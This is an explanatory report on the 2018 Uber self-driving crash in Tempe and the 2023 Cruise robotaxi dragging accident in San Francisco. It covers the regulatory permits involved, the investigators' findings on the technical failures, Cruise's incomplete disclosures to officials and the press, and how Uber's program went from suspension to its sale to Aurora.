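# Driverless car programs after the 2018 Uber and 2023 Cruise accidents

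## The two accidents and the permits that companies depended on

A driverless car program is a company's effort to develop cars that drive themselves and, eventually, to sell rides in them. Each car has an automated driving system, the sensors, software and controls that drive it without human input under set conditions, such as fair weather in one mapped part of a city. During tests, a company usually keeps a safety driver in the car, an employee whose job is to watch the road and take over when needed. A robotaxi carries passengers with no human driver.

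Two American programs, Uber's and Cruise's, each ended within three years of an accident that killed or badly injured a pedestrian. Other companies, especially Waymo, kept expanding. It is hard to tell whether the accidents caused the two programs to end or only made them end sooner, and equally hard to tell whether the accidents slowed other companies.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG), struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking down toward a phone, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). By the next day, Uber had stopped its tests in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco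 and Toronto (Korosec, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*, 2018). Uber sold ATG to another developer, Aurora, in December 2020.

Cruise was a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. On the evening of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over, leaving her severely injured. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a reconstruction by an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the robotaxi had no safety driver or passengers aboard. Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that the robotaxi had dragged her. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permission to drive without a human at the wheel, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding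 Cruise's robotaxis.

### The industry on each date

The two accidents happened at very different stages of the industry's development. In March 2018 the industry consisted mostly of tests with safety drivers. Fifty manufacturers held California permits for such tests, according to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018). No company could yet get a California permit to test with the driver's seat empty. The state had already approved rules for those permits, and the rules took effect on April 2, fifteen days after Herzberg's death. Around Phoenix, Waymo (the former Google project, now part of Alphabet), Intel and Cruise were testing alongside Uber. Uber had hoped to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by that December, according to Morris's *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving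 Crash* (2018). The Tempe accident therefore interrupted tests, and any loss to the public was of a service that did not exist yet.

By October 2023, Cruise and Waymo could both charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, so an accident could interrupt a business. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether a company may carry and charge passengers, had given Cruise the state's first permit to charge for driverless rides in June 2022. The permit limited Cruise to 30 cars on select streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour, according to the CPUC's announcement. On August 10, 2023, less than eight weeks before the Cruise accident, the commission let both companies charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour (CPUC, 2023). Until then, Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was in the car. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra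 Mawakana, told Fortune (2023) that the permit was "the true beginning of our commercial operations in San Francisco."

By then, Cruise's cars had already obstructed emergency crews and blocked streets. A week after the August vote, one of them collided with a fire truck, injuring the car's passenger. The state asked Cruise to scale back, as Koopman recounts.

### Who can stop a program

States hold most of the power, and California has the most elaborate permit system. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) issues three permits, and the CPUC issues its own in addition. A company needs one from each agency to carry passengers. The table pairs the two agencies' permits, using the program descriptions in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. The permit counts for January 2019 come from the NTSB, and those for late 2026 come from the California DMV's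 lists (2026).

| DMV permit | What the company may do | What the CPUC can add | January 2019 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Test on public roads with a trained operator driving or watching | Passengers, no fares | 62 | 26 |
| Driverless testing | Test with nobody at the wheel, in approved places and conditions | Passengers, no fares | 1 | 6 |
| Deployment | Offer a service to the public, beyond testing | Passengers and fares | 0 | 4 |

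Waymo held the only driverless permit in 2019 and had not used it when the NTSB finished its report that November. Neither Uber nor Cruise appears on the 2026 lists, though Aurora holds a permit to test with a safety driver. Companies can hold deployment permits without running robotaxis. Mercedes-Benz has one for daytime freeway driving at up to 40 miles an hour.

The CPUC requires its permit holders to keep the matching DMV permit in good standing, so a company that loses its DMV permit also puts its CPUC permit at risk. On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits at once. KQED reported that the CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permission to carry the public, paid or unpaid. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) includes among its grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had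 misrepresented safety information. The DMV's suspension had no end date and would last until Cruise satisfied the department.

The DMV left Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver in place, and California had no authority over Cruise's cars in other states. Cruise nonetheless halted its operations nationwide that month. Uber also stopped voluntarily in four cities, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing in that state. Neither stoppage can therefore be attributed entirely to regulators.

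Arizona required far less of companies. Uber began testing there in December 2016, after it had to shut down in San Francisco because it lacked the proper permit, Korosec reported. Under the governor's 2015 executive order, Arizona required no application, only that somebody, inside the car or elsewhere, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A new order on March 1, 2018, less than three weeks before the accident, dealt mainly with empty cars. Companies testing those had to send the state's transportation department a written statement within 60 days after testing began, covering a few basics such as insurance and the car's ability to come to a safe stop. The department had no process for checking whether the statement was true. Cars with a person inside only had to comply with existing traffic and vehicle law. Uber's cars always had a person inside, so Uber filed nothing, as the NTSB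 found. The governor's suspension applied only to Uber, so its competitors could continue testing.

Cities mostly have to ask the state to restrict driverless cars. San Francisco, where both robotaxi services ran, "cannot revoke or limit those permits," according to the *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy* of its transport agency, the SFMTA. When Waymo applied to charge for driverless rides, the city filed a formal protest, asking the state to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours and to let the fleet grow only in steps. Commission staff decided that these were policy objections, which do not qualify as a protest, and treated the filing as an ordinary comment, according to the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Waymo LLC's Application* (2023). After the August vote, the city attorney asked for a rehearing, and in December the city went to court to have Waymo's permit revoked,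 according to The Robot Report. Cities have gained a little power since then. Under rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026, local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area during an incident, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

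At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and can investigate defects and obtain recalls, while the states license drivers and regulate how people drive. This division is hard to apply to a vehicle that drives itself. Congress had not passed a law to resolve the problem when the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* described it, and *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (Souweidane, 2026) still listed keeping the status quo among Congress's options. At the time of the NTSB's Tempe report, NHTSA had no safety standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, and 16 had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB can only make recommendations.

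NHTSA can still cause a company a lot of trouble, but its investigations do not take cars off the road by themselves. The agency described its inquiry into Cruise in a memo dated October 16, 2023, and Cruise's robotaxis kept driving in San Francisco for eight more days, until the DMV acted.

A parent company can also end a driverless program, even one that every regulator would allow, without legal grounds or a hearing. These programs spend heavily for years before they earn much, so they depend on the parent company's money. Uber's chief executive had considered shutting down the self-driving unit even before the accident, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*.

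### Three meanings of "delay"

People can mean different things when they say an accident "set back driverless cars", and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

In its plainest sense, delay means that one company's program stops, which this report calls program delay. Suspension orders, company announcements and permit lists provide dates for it, though its end can be hard to date. Uber ATG was off public roads for nine months, until December 20, 2018. It returned on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 miles an hour, after previously testing at up to 45. Whether the delay ended that day depends on what one thinks the program was for.

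Service delay means the public gets driverless rides, from any company, later than it otherwise would have. A company can close without delaying service if a competitor picks up its riders. If lawmakers or investors turn against the whole industry after an accident, the delay can be long even though the company responsible survives. The evidence here covers the whole industry: when services opened, how many miles the cars drove, which firms raised money and which gave up.

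Technical delay means that driving systems improve more slowly. It is the hardest of the three to measure because companies keep most of their performance data private, and a halt does not necessarily cause it. Six months into Uber's halt, its engineers replayed the Tempe crash in simulation with their newest software, and the simulated car braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and missed the pedestrian. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash it had strong reason to fix, but its software had changed a good deal while the cars were off the road.

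### What would have happened anyway

Each kind of delay is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the accident. Nobody can observe the latter, and it is unusually hard to guess for Uber and Cruise because both already had serious problems before their accidents.

Uber planned to launch in Arizona by December 2018 and never did, but it would quite possibly have missed that date and sold its driverless car unit even without the accident. The cars were nowhere near ready. In one week of March 2017, Uber's safety drivers had to take over once every 0.8 miles, slightly worse than in January, according to internal documents described by Morris (2017). A year later the cars were still missing a target of 13 miles between interventions, Jalopnik noted, while Waymo's had averaged almost 5,600. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Waymo reported its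 figure to California's regulators, Uber's came from internal papers about Arizona, and the companies may not have counted the same events. But differences in counting do not explain a gap of more than four hundredfold. Waymo also had a head start of about seven years, as the New York Times reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi pointed out in Inverse's *Uber's Self-Driving Car Crisis Began Before Arizona Crash*, and Uber had enormous quarterly losses.

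Cruise was not obviously behind Waymo, having won the right to charge for driverless rides more than a year earlier. But it depended on General Motors for money and on California for permits, and the state's regulators had been losing patience with it for months. Without the crash, Cruise might have kept its permits, or lost them over the next incident. It might also have kept them if it had given regulators a full account of the crash the next morning. The law firm that Cruise hired to investigate called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound," in a passage that Koopman quotes. If that is right, Cruise's silence about the dragging caused a good part of the delay, though Koopman thinks the car's technical failings were serious in their own right.

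Permits can also take months without an accident. Waymo applied for its San Francisco fare permit in December 2022 and waited eight months for an answer, with no accident of its own to explain the wait. A delay of several months is therefore weak evidence that an accident caused it.

Comparing each company with a competitor that had no accident would avoid these problems only if the accident did not affect the competitor too. Waymo is the obvious comparison for Cruise, since it operated in the same city under the same two agencies, but Koopman expected the Cruise crash to have lasting effects throughout the industry. Such spillover could bias the comparison in either direction. Regulators may have grown stricter with everyone, in which case the difference between the two companies afterwards understates what Cruise lost. Waymo may instead have gained by picking up Cruise's riders and engineers,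 in which case the difference overstates Cruise's loss. The two companies also differed before the crash. Most of the traffic-blocking incidents that San Francisco had documented before the August vote did not involve Waymo, and the city admitted that it could not tell whether Waymo's cars drove better or had simply driven less.

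## What the accident investigations found

Regulators can stop one company and leave its competitors alone if that company's carelessness caused a crash, but this solves little if the cause was something every company does. The accident investigations are the best evidence of which was the case in Tempe and San Francisco, but they are not equally independent. The NTSB, which had no stake in Uber, investigated the Tempe crash, while the most detailed evidence on the San Francisco crash comes from two reports that Cruise paid for.

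### Tempe

On the night of the crash, the Uber car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the safety driver had completed it 73 times.

The car's radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away and the car was traveling at 44 mph. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The table uses published NTSB data to show how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

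| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
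| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from how objects of that type usually move. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually continues along the lane. But each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted her crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block, since it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

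The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second when an emergency called for hard braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely. It no longer could, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked only afterward. The car had slowed by a few miles an hour before impact, mainly because it was approaching a planned right turn.

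The car, a Volvo, came with a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. Uber turned this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Uber fixed both problems before it resumed testing. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in a favorable result. But Thatcham Research, a British organization, ran a similar test on a closed track, using a car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

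The safety driver was the last safeguard, but her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down toward it, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance began about six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the crash. The road was much brighter than it looks in the car's video, where Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. When police re-enacted the scene at the same hour, an officer driving the car could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away.

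The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the 2018 Uber crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of safety drivers, and too little protection against their complacency, all of which it blamed on an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as factors Arizona's weak oversight of automated vehicle testing and the decision of Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian who was killed, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

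This ranking puts the safety driver first, but much of the NTSB's evidence concerns Uber. Uber ATG had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager without any experience in safety management. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's. Uber had good reason to check, because in the eleven months to February 2018 its few reviews caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rules, and it fired nine of them.

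Uber had also recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one employee watched the road from the driver's seat while another sat beside them and logged events on a laptop. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made logging easier, and using one person per car let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and made the remaining employee's job harder. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have kept the safety driver from streaming a television show for a whole shift.

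Uber's crash record gave little warning of the problems investigators found. Since September 2016, its cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

### San Francisco

Cruise commissioned two reports on its crash. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analyzed the technical causes, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and the press. Cruise filed the law firm's report with the CPUC in January 2024, with a heavily redacted version of Exponent's attached (Cruise, 2024). The timeline below follows Koopman, who compiled it from both reports.

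The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first and was in it for 2.6 seconds. During that time, the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 mph because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that speeding up left the car less time to react to anything unexpected. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking.

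The Cruise software had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent a crash between two other road users. It lost track of her within a second of the Nissan's impact and recognized her only intermittently after that.

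The impact threw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of the car and 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked at that instant. It took about half a second to send a braking command and hit her at 18.6 mph. Koopman acknowledges that some delay may be unavoidable in practice, but even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

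The car ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again.

The Cruise car pulled over after hitting the pedestrian because its software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The software identified the type of collision from where it had tracked objects just before the impact, and it had barely been tracking her. The car's own body also blocked its lidar, which measures distances with lasers, from detecting much of the area where it hit her. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but Cruise had programmed it to pull over after a side impact and reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stopped state, such as parking at the curb. In a blog post about the findings, Cruise says a mapping error also contributed, because it kept the software from registering that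 the car was already in the outermost lane.

The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras had her legs in view the whole time, but the software did not identify them. The car stopped only because her body caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, too late to prevent the dragging.

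Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, which is not very reassuring because it suggests that the car mostly worked as Cruise had designed it. Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed hitting something and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman suspects that Cruise programmed its cars to pull over so quickly partly because the city had heavily criticized it for blocking traffic. This is plausible, but the explanation does not appear in the unredacted parts of the reports.

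### What Cruise told officials and the public

Some of Cruise's contractors had reason to suspect the dragging that night, and one photographed a trail of blood leading to the car. Its employees mostly found out the next morning. At 3:45 a.m. on October 3, a director posted in an internal chat channel with 77 employees that the car had stopped and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian had been under it at the time, and the director replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed.

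Early news reports had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, so overnight Cruise began showing reporters a video that ended at about the moment its car hit the pedestrian. It also told them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. At 6:45 a.m., senior leaders discussed the dragging and decided not to correct that statement. Staff went on showing the video and repeating the false claim into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Two days later, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether its car had dragged the woman, and the company chose not to answer.

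Cruise planned to play officials the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and wait for questions. Its staff knew how much the dragging mattered. Notes from a preparatory meeting record a company lawyer's view that it was the "biggest issue candidly." But nobody from Cruise brought it up in the day's first meetings, with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. The home internet connection of the employee playing the video kept failing, so those officials may never have seen the dragging. San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department watched the video without trouble that day and asked about the dragging, but they had no power over Cruise's permits.

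NHTSA received a copy of the full video within hours, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written crash reports to the agency, which were due one day and ten days after the crash. Cruise first included it in the third report, on November 2. By then the DMV had obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. The firm found that Cruise had meant to inform officials by playing the video, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It blamed poor leadership, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a fixation on correcting the early news reports. It could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen.

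Cruise has a reasonable defense. The Nissan's driver started the accident and fled, and the early news reports were wrong. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video and showed it to the police, which a company determined to hide the dragging from the government would be unlikely to do. By its own count, Cruise had driven more than five million miles before the accident without injuring a pedestrian. Afterward it published Quinn Emanuel's report, accepted all of the recommendations, recalled 950 cars to update their software and parted with many of its leaders.

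Parts of Cruise's defense are weak, though. Its blog post said that the car "unavoidably" hit the woman, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation about braking. Cruise also could not fairly claim to have been waiting for officials to ask, because any complete answer to NHTSA's questions would have included the dragging. According to the report that Cruise filed, NHTSA emailed before their October 3 meeting to ask how the car moved after the impact and whether Cruise's software or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped under the car.

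Critics also object to what Quinn Emanuel left out. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included General Motors, and that it quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but revealed nothing about General Motors' own. Yet General Motors had urged Cruise to mention the dragging in its third report to NHTSA. Some potential witnesses were unavailable, in part because Cruise had laid off nearly a quarter of its staff. Smith also complains that the redactions in Exponent's analysis hide even the number of cameras on the car. He thinks Cruise behaved worst toward the public, whom it misled on purpose at some point, and that Quinn Emanuel's conclusions were too gentle about this. The internal messages support him. After Cruise had told the press something false, its head of communications wrote that the company had "no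 obligation to share anything with the press."

Smith also faults the many critics of Cruise who now summarize the accident as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian," which leaves out the hit-and-run driver and the attempt to cover up the dragging.

Koopman thinks that the law firm got the basic facts right, but he advises readers to assume that a firm paid by Cruise would resolve ambiguities in Cruise's favor. The firm interviewed no regulators and few of the contractors, some of whom seem to have been the first to know about the dragging. Safety engineering was outside the scope of both reports, so neither covers how Cruise assessed risks, what it tested or which hazards it already knew about. The NTSB examined Uber's safety practices in detail, but these reports contain nothing comparable for Cruise, so it is much harder to tell whether the San Francisco car's technical faults came from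 unusually poor practices at Cruise or from problems that any robotaxi company would have had in 2023.

### Which causes rivals might share

The table sorts the main causes by whether they seem specific to the company or likely to affect its competitors too. The sorting is partly guesswork because neither set of investigators examined a competitor, so they could not show whether other companies did the same things.

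| | Mostly the company's own | Rivals might share |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Pausing before emergency braking; turning off Volvo's system; ignoring mid-block crossings; one unsupervised safety driver; no safety department | Complacent safety drivers; trouble classifying people; weak state and federal oversight |
| San Francisco | Pulling over at once after a suspected side impact; misleading the press; not telling regulators about the dragging | Losing track of people in unusual situations; poor sensing near and under the car; reluctance to volunteer bad news |

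Of the causes that other companies might share with Uber, complacency has the best evidence. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as it becomes more reliable. The NTSB cites research that found this in air traffic control and industrial monitoring, and it had already blamed inattentive drivers for two crashes of ordinary cars with partial automation. Any company testing with safety drivers faces this problem, and a second person or an attention monitor only reduces it. By late 2019, every company testing in Pennsylvania had two people in each car, but this was after the crash and new state guidance, so it does not show that Uber had been unusual in using only one person.

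Losing track of people is probably a shared problem too. Uber's software discarded Herzberg's previous positions, and Cruise's lost a woman it had been tracking for more than half a minute. The details differed, but two unrelated companies had trouble following a person in plain view, five years apart. That suggests a hard technical problem as well as bad engineering.

Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging looks like the clearest case of a fault specific to one company, though it may partly reflect a wider habit. Koopman describes a common attitude in the industry that companies should tell regulators nothing unless asked. If he is right, Cruise took that habit to an extreme, and its competitors had reason to change their own practices.

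A fault peculiar to one company gives regulators little reason to suspend the others. Arizona suspended only Uber, and California suspended only Cruise, but both states acted before the investigations were finished. Arizona acted eight days after the Tempe crash, almost 20 months before the NTSB finished its report, and California's DMV acted three months before Quinn Emanuel finished its report. The regulators had to rely on their early impressions. They may have thought the faults were peculiar to those companies, or they may simply have suspended whichever company had just had a crash.

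Faults that companies share are more likely to lead to rules for all of them. Arizona had still not tightened its rules by late 2019, when the NTSB urged the state to require an application from every company. The NTSB also urged NHTSA to make safety self-assessments compulsory. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that Uber's testing practices had significantly influenced their 2018 guidance, which applied to all companies. Uber's competitors there faced extra requirements as a result, but not a halt.

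The investigations cannot show how much delay either accident caused. Investigators wanted to know why the cars hit people, so they had no reason to ask whether Uber would otherwise have launched its service or whether General Motors would have kept funding Cruise. Quinn Emanuel came closest when it blamed the suspension on Cruise's own conduct, but that is a claim about why the DMV acted, and the firm interviewed no one at the DMV.

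## Uber's program from suspension to sale

Uber's test cars were off public roads for 276 days after the Tempe crash. They returned on a much smaller scale, and almost two years later Uber agreed to sell the unit that ran them.

### Nine months off the road

Uber told the NTSB that it had stopped testing everywhere on March 19, 2018, as a precaution while it reviewed its testing procedures, organization and safety culture. Arizona suspended Uber's testing a week later. In May, Uber permanently closed its test program in the state, where it had hoped to launch a service that December. *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) reported that Uber laid off about 300 test drivers there. The Tempe operation had 40 test cars and 16 supervisors. Fortune's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018)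 reported that Uber would stay out of Arizona whatever the federal investigators found.

Uber wanted to resume testing by the summer in Pittsburgh, where ATG had its headquarters. The city's mayor, William Peduto, learned of the plan from social media and objected. He wanted Uber to wait until the federal investigation was over, and to keep its cars to 25 mph so that they would be less likely to kill a pedestrian they hit. He also wanted the cars to alert the safety driver whenever they exceeded the speed limit. Uber resumed testing about three months later than planned, before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and kept its cars to 25 mph.

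Legal proceedings did little to slow the program. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, and in March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023, more than two years after Uber sold its self-driving unit, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

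### The restart

Pennsylvania gave Uber permission to resume testing in December 2018. Sherman (2018) reported in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Road for Further Testing* that Uber would run its cars only in daylight and dry weather. The table compares the new program with the old one.

| | Before the crash | From December 20, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Tempe, Scottsdale, Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto | One-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
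| Top speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Conditions | Day and night | Daytime, dry weather |
| Employees in each car | One | Two |
| Emergency braking | After a one-second pause, and hard only if that would prevent the crash | At once, even if it would only soften the crash |
| Volvo's own braking system | Off | On |
| Checks on safety drivers | Occasional review of video | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor |
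| Longest time at the wheel | 10 hours | 4 hours per shift |

Some of these limits changed little for Uber. Putting two people in each car only restored an old rule. The restart rules also banned passengers, but Uber had already stopped carrying them in November 2017 to focus on development.

Uber also removed the software's pause before emergency braking and let the car brake more abruptly. The new software kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber phased out the pause gradually and told the NTSB that false alarms had not caused any increase in hard braking, though this was only for driving at the new, lower speeds.

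When Uber simulated the Tempe crash, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 290 feet away and predicted that she would cross, in time for the car to miss her. This shows that Uber had repaired the faults that killed her, but it is much weaker evidence of how the car would have handled a different surprise. The simulation used software from September 2018, so Uber had a version that could pass this test about three months before the cars returned. It probably spent the rest of the suspension on other work, such as retraining, outside reviews and getting permission.

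Uber also hired an experienced head of safety and put a former aviation safety manager in charge of operational safety. It moved safety and training staff out of the operations department, so they no longer reported to the people who ran the tests. Former safety drivers had to complete at least 30 more hours of training before they could return. Uber began to enforce its drug-testing policy, which it had applied so loosely that it never tested the Tempe safety driver, even after the crash. Any employee could now ask for vehicle testing to stop over a safety concern.

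Uber also planned a longer-term reform, a safety management system, which is a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. Airlines already used such systems. In May 2019 Uber told investigators that it would need four to five years to complete its own, but it sold ATG, its self-driving unit, less than two years later.

Uber's testing was still very limited when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019, eleven months after the restart. Its cars were still driving the same loop at the same speed, whereas before the crash they had driven roughly 560,000 miles on one Tempe route alone. The official halt lasted nine months, but Uber went at least twenty months without testing anywhere near its earlier scale.

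### Investors after the crash

Large investors still backed Uber after the crash. Toyota invested $500 million in Uber in August 2018, when Uber had no self-driving cars on public roads. In April 2019, Toyota (2019) announced that it would join the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund in investing $1 billion in ATG itself, which became a separate company valued at $7.25 billion. Toyota promised up to $300 million more over three years. Reuters reported in The Express Tribune (2019) that the investment came despite growing disillusion with self-driving cars.

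Thirteen months after Herzberg's death, with the cars confined to a one-mile loop, three investors still thought ATG was worth billions, which is strong evidence that the crash did not finish the program.

Their valuation may be unreliable, though. SoftBank stood to gain if ATG looked valuable, because it already owned part of Uber, which was about to list its shares on the stock market. Toyota was a business partner as well as an investor. No one can know what the same investors would have paid without the crash. They might have paid more, in which case the crash harmed ATG financially in a way the headline figure doesn't show.

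Uber became a public company in May 2019, and ATG was expensive to own. Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that ATG was spending about $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. That rate of spending fits Uber's own results on Business Wire, which show a loss of $130 million on ATG and other technology programs in the last quarter of 2019, before interest, taxes, depreciation and some other costs.

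The pandemic then damaged Uber's rides business, which was supposed to pay for the self-driving program. Revenue from rides fell 67%, from about $2.4 billion in the second quarter of 2019 to $790 million in the second quarter of 2020, according to Uber's results on Business Wire. Delivery revenue doubled, but delivery was still losing money.

Uber cut its spending on self-driving cars, but its profit from rides fell faster. In the last quarter of 2020, the loss on ATG and other technology programs was $72 million, 45% less than a year before. Profit from rides, by the same measure, fell from $742 million to $293 million. As a share of that profit, the loss rose from less than a fifth to about a quarter.

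Two Uber investors, SoftBank and Benchmark, had spent months privately urging its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, to rethink the self-driving strategy. On December 7, 2020, Uber announced that it would sell ATG, its self-driving unit, to Aurora, a startup run by Chris Urmson, who had once led Google's self-driving project. Uber took payment in Aurora shares and invested $400 million in the company, which gave it a 26% stake. Together, Uber and ATG's employees and other investors held 40%.

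The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, so 40% was worth $4 billion. Subtracting Uber's $400 million leaves about $3.6 billion for ATG, half of what investors had valued it at 20 months earlier. Even that may be too high, because it depends on the new price of Aurora's shares, and investors had valued Aurora at only about $3 billion the year before.

### Why Uber sold

Crowe (2020) wrote in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era* that "certainly there was no recovering from the fatal accident," but the article also contains several other reasons for Uber to sell the unit.

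Uber's legal fight with Waymo probably weakened its self-driving program, but it cannot explain much about the timing of the sale. In 2016 Uber paid $680 million for Otto, a self-driving truck startup whose co-founder, Anthony Levandowski, had helped build Google's first self-driving car. Waymo sued Uber the next year for stealing trade secrets. Uber fired Levandowski, a leading engineer, and in February 2018 it settled for $250 million in shares. The settlement came a month before the crash and almost three years before the sale, and investors put $1 billion into ATG in between.

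Poor technology is a better explanation. Shortly before the crash, an Uber employee reportedly complained in an email that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that the cars were hitting something every 15,000 miles. The records that Uber gave the NTSB list only 37 crashes and other incidents, which is hard to reconcile with the email. Perhaps much of the damage happened while people were driving, or Uber did not record small knocks. Either way, at least one employee thought the program was doing badly before Herzberg died.

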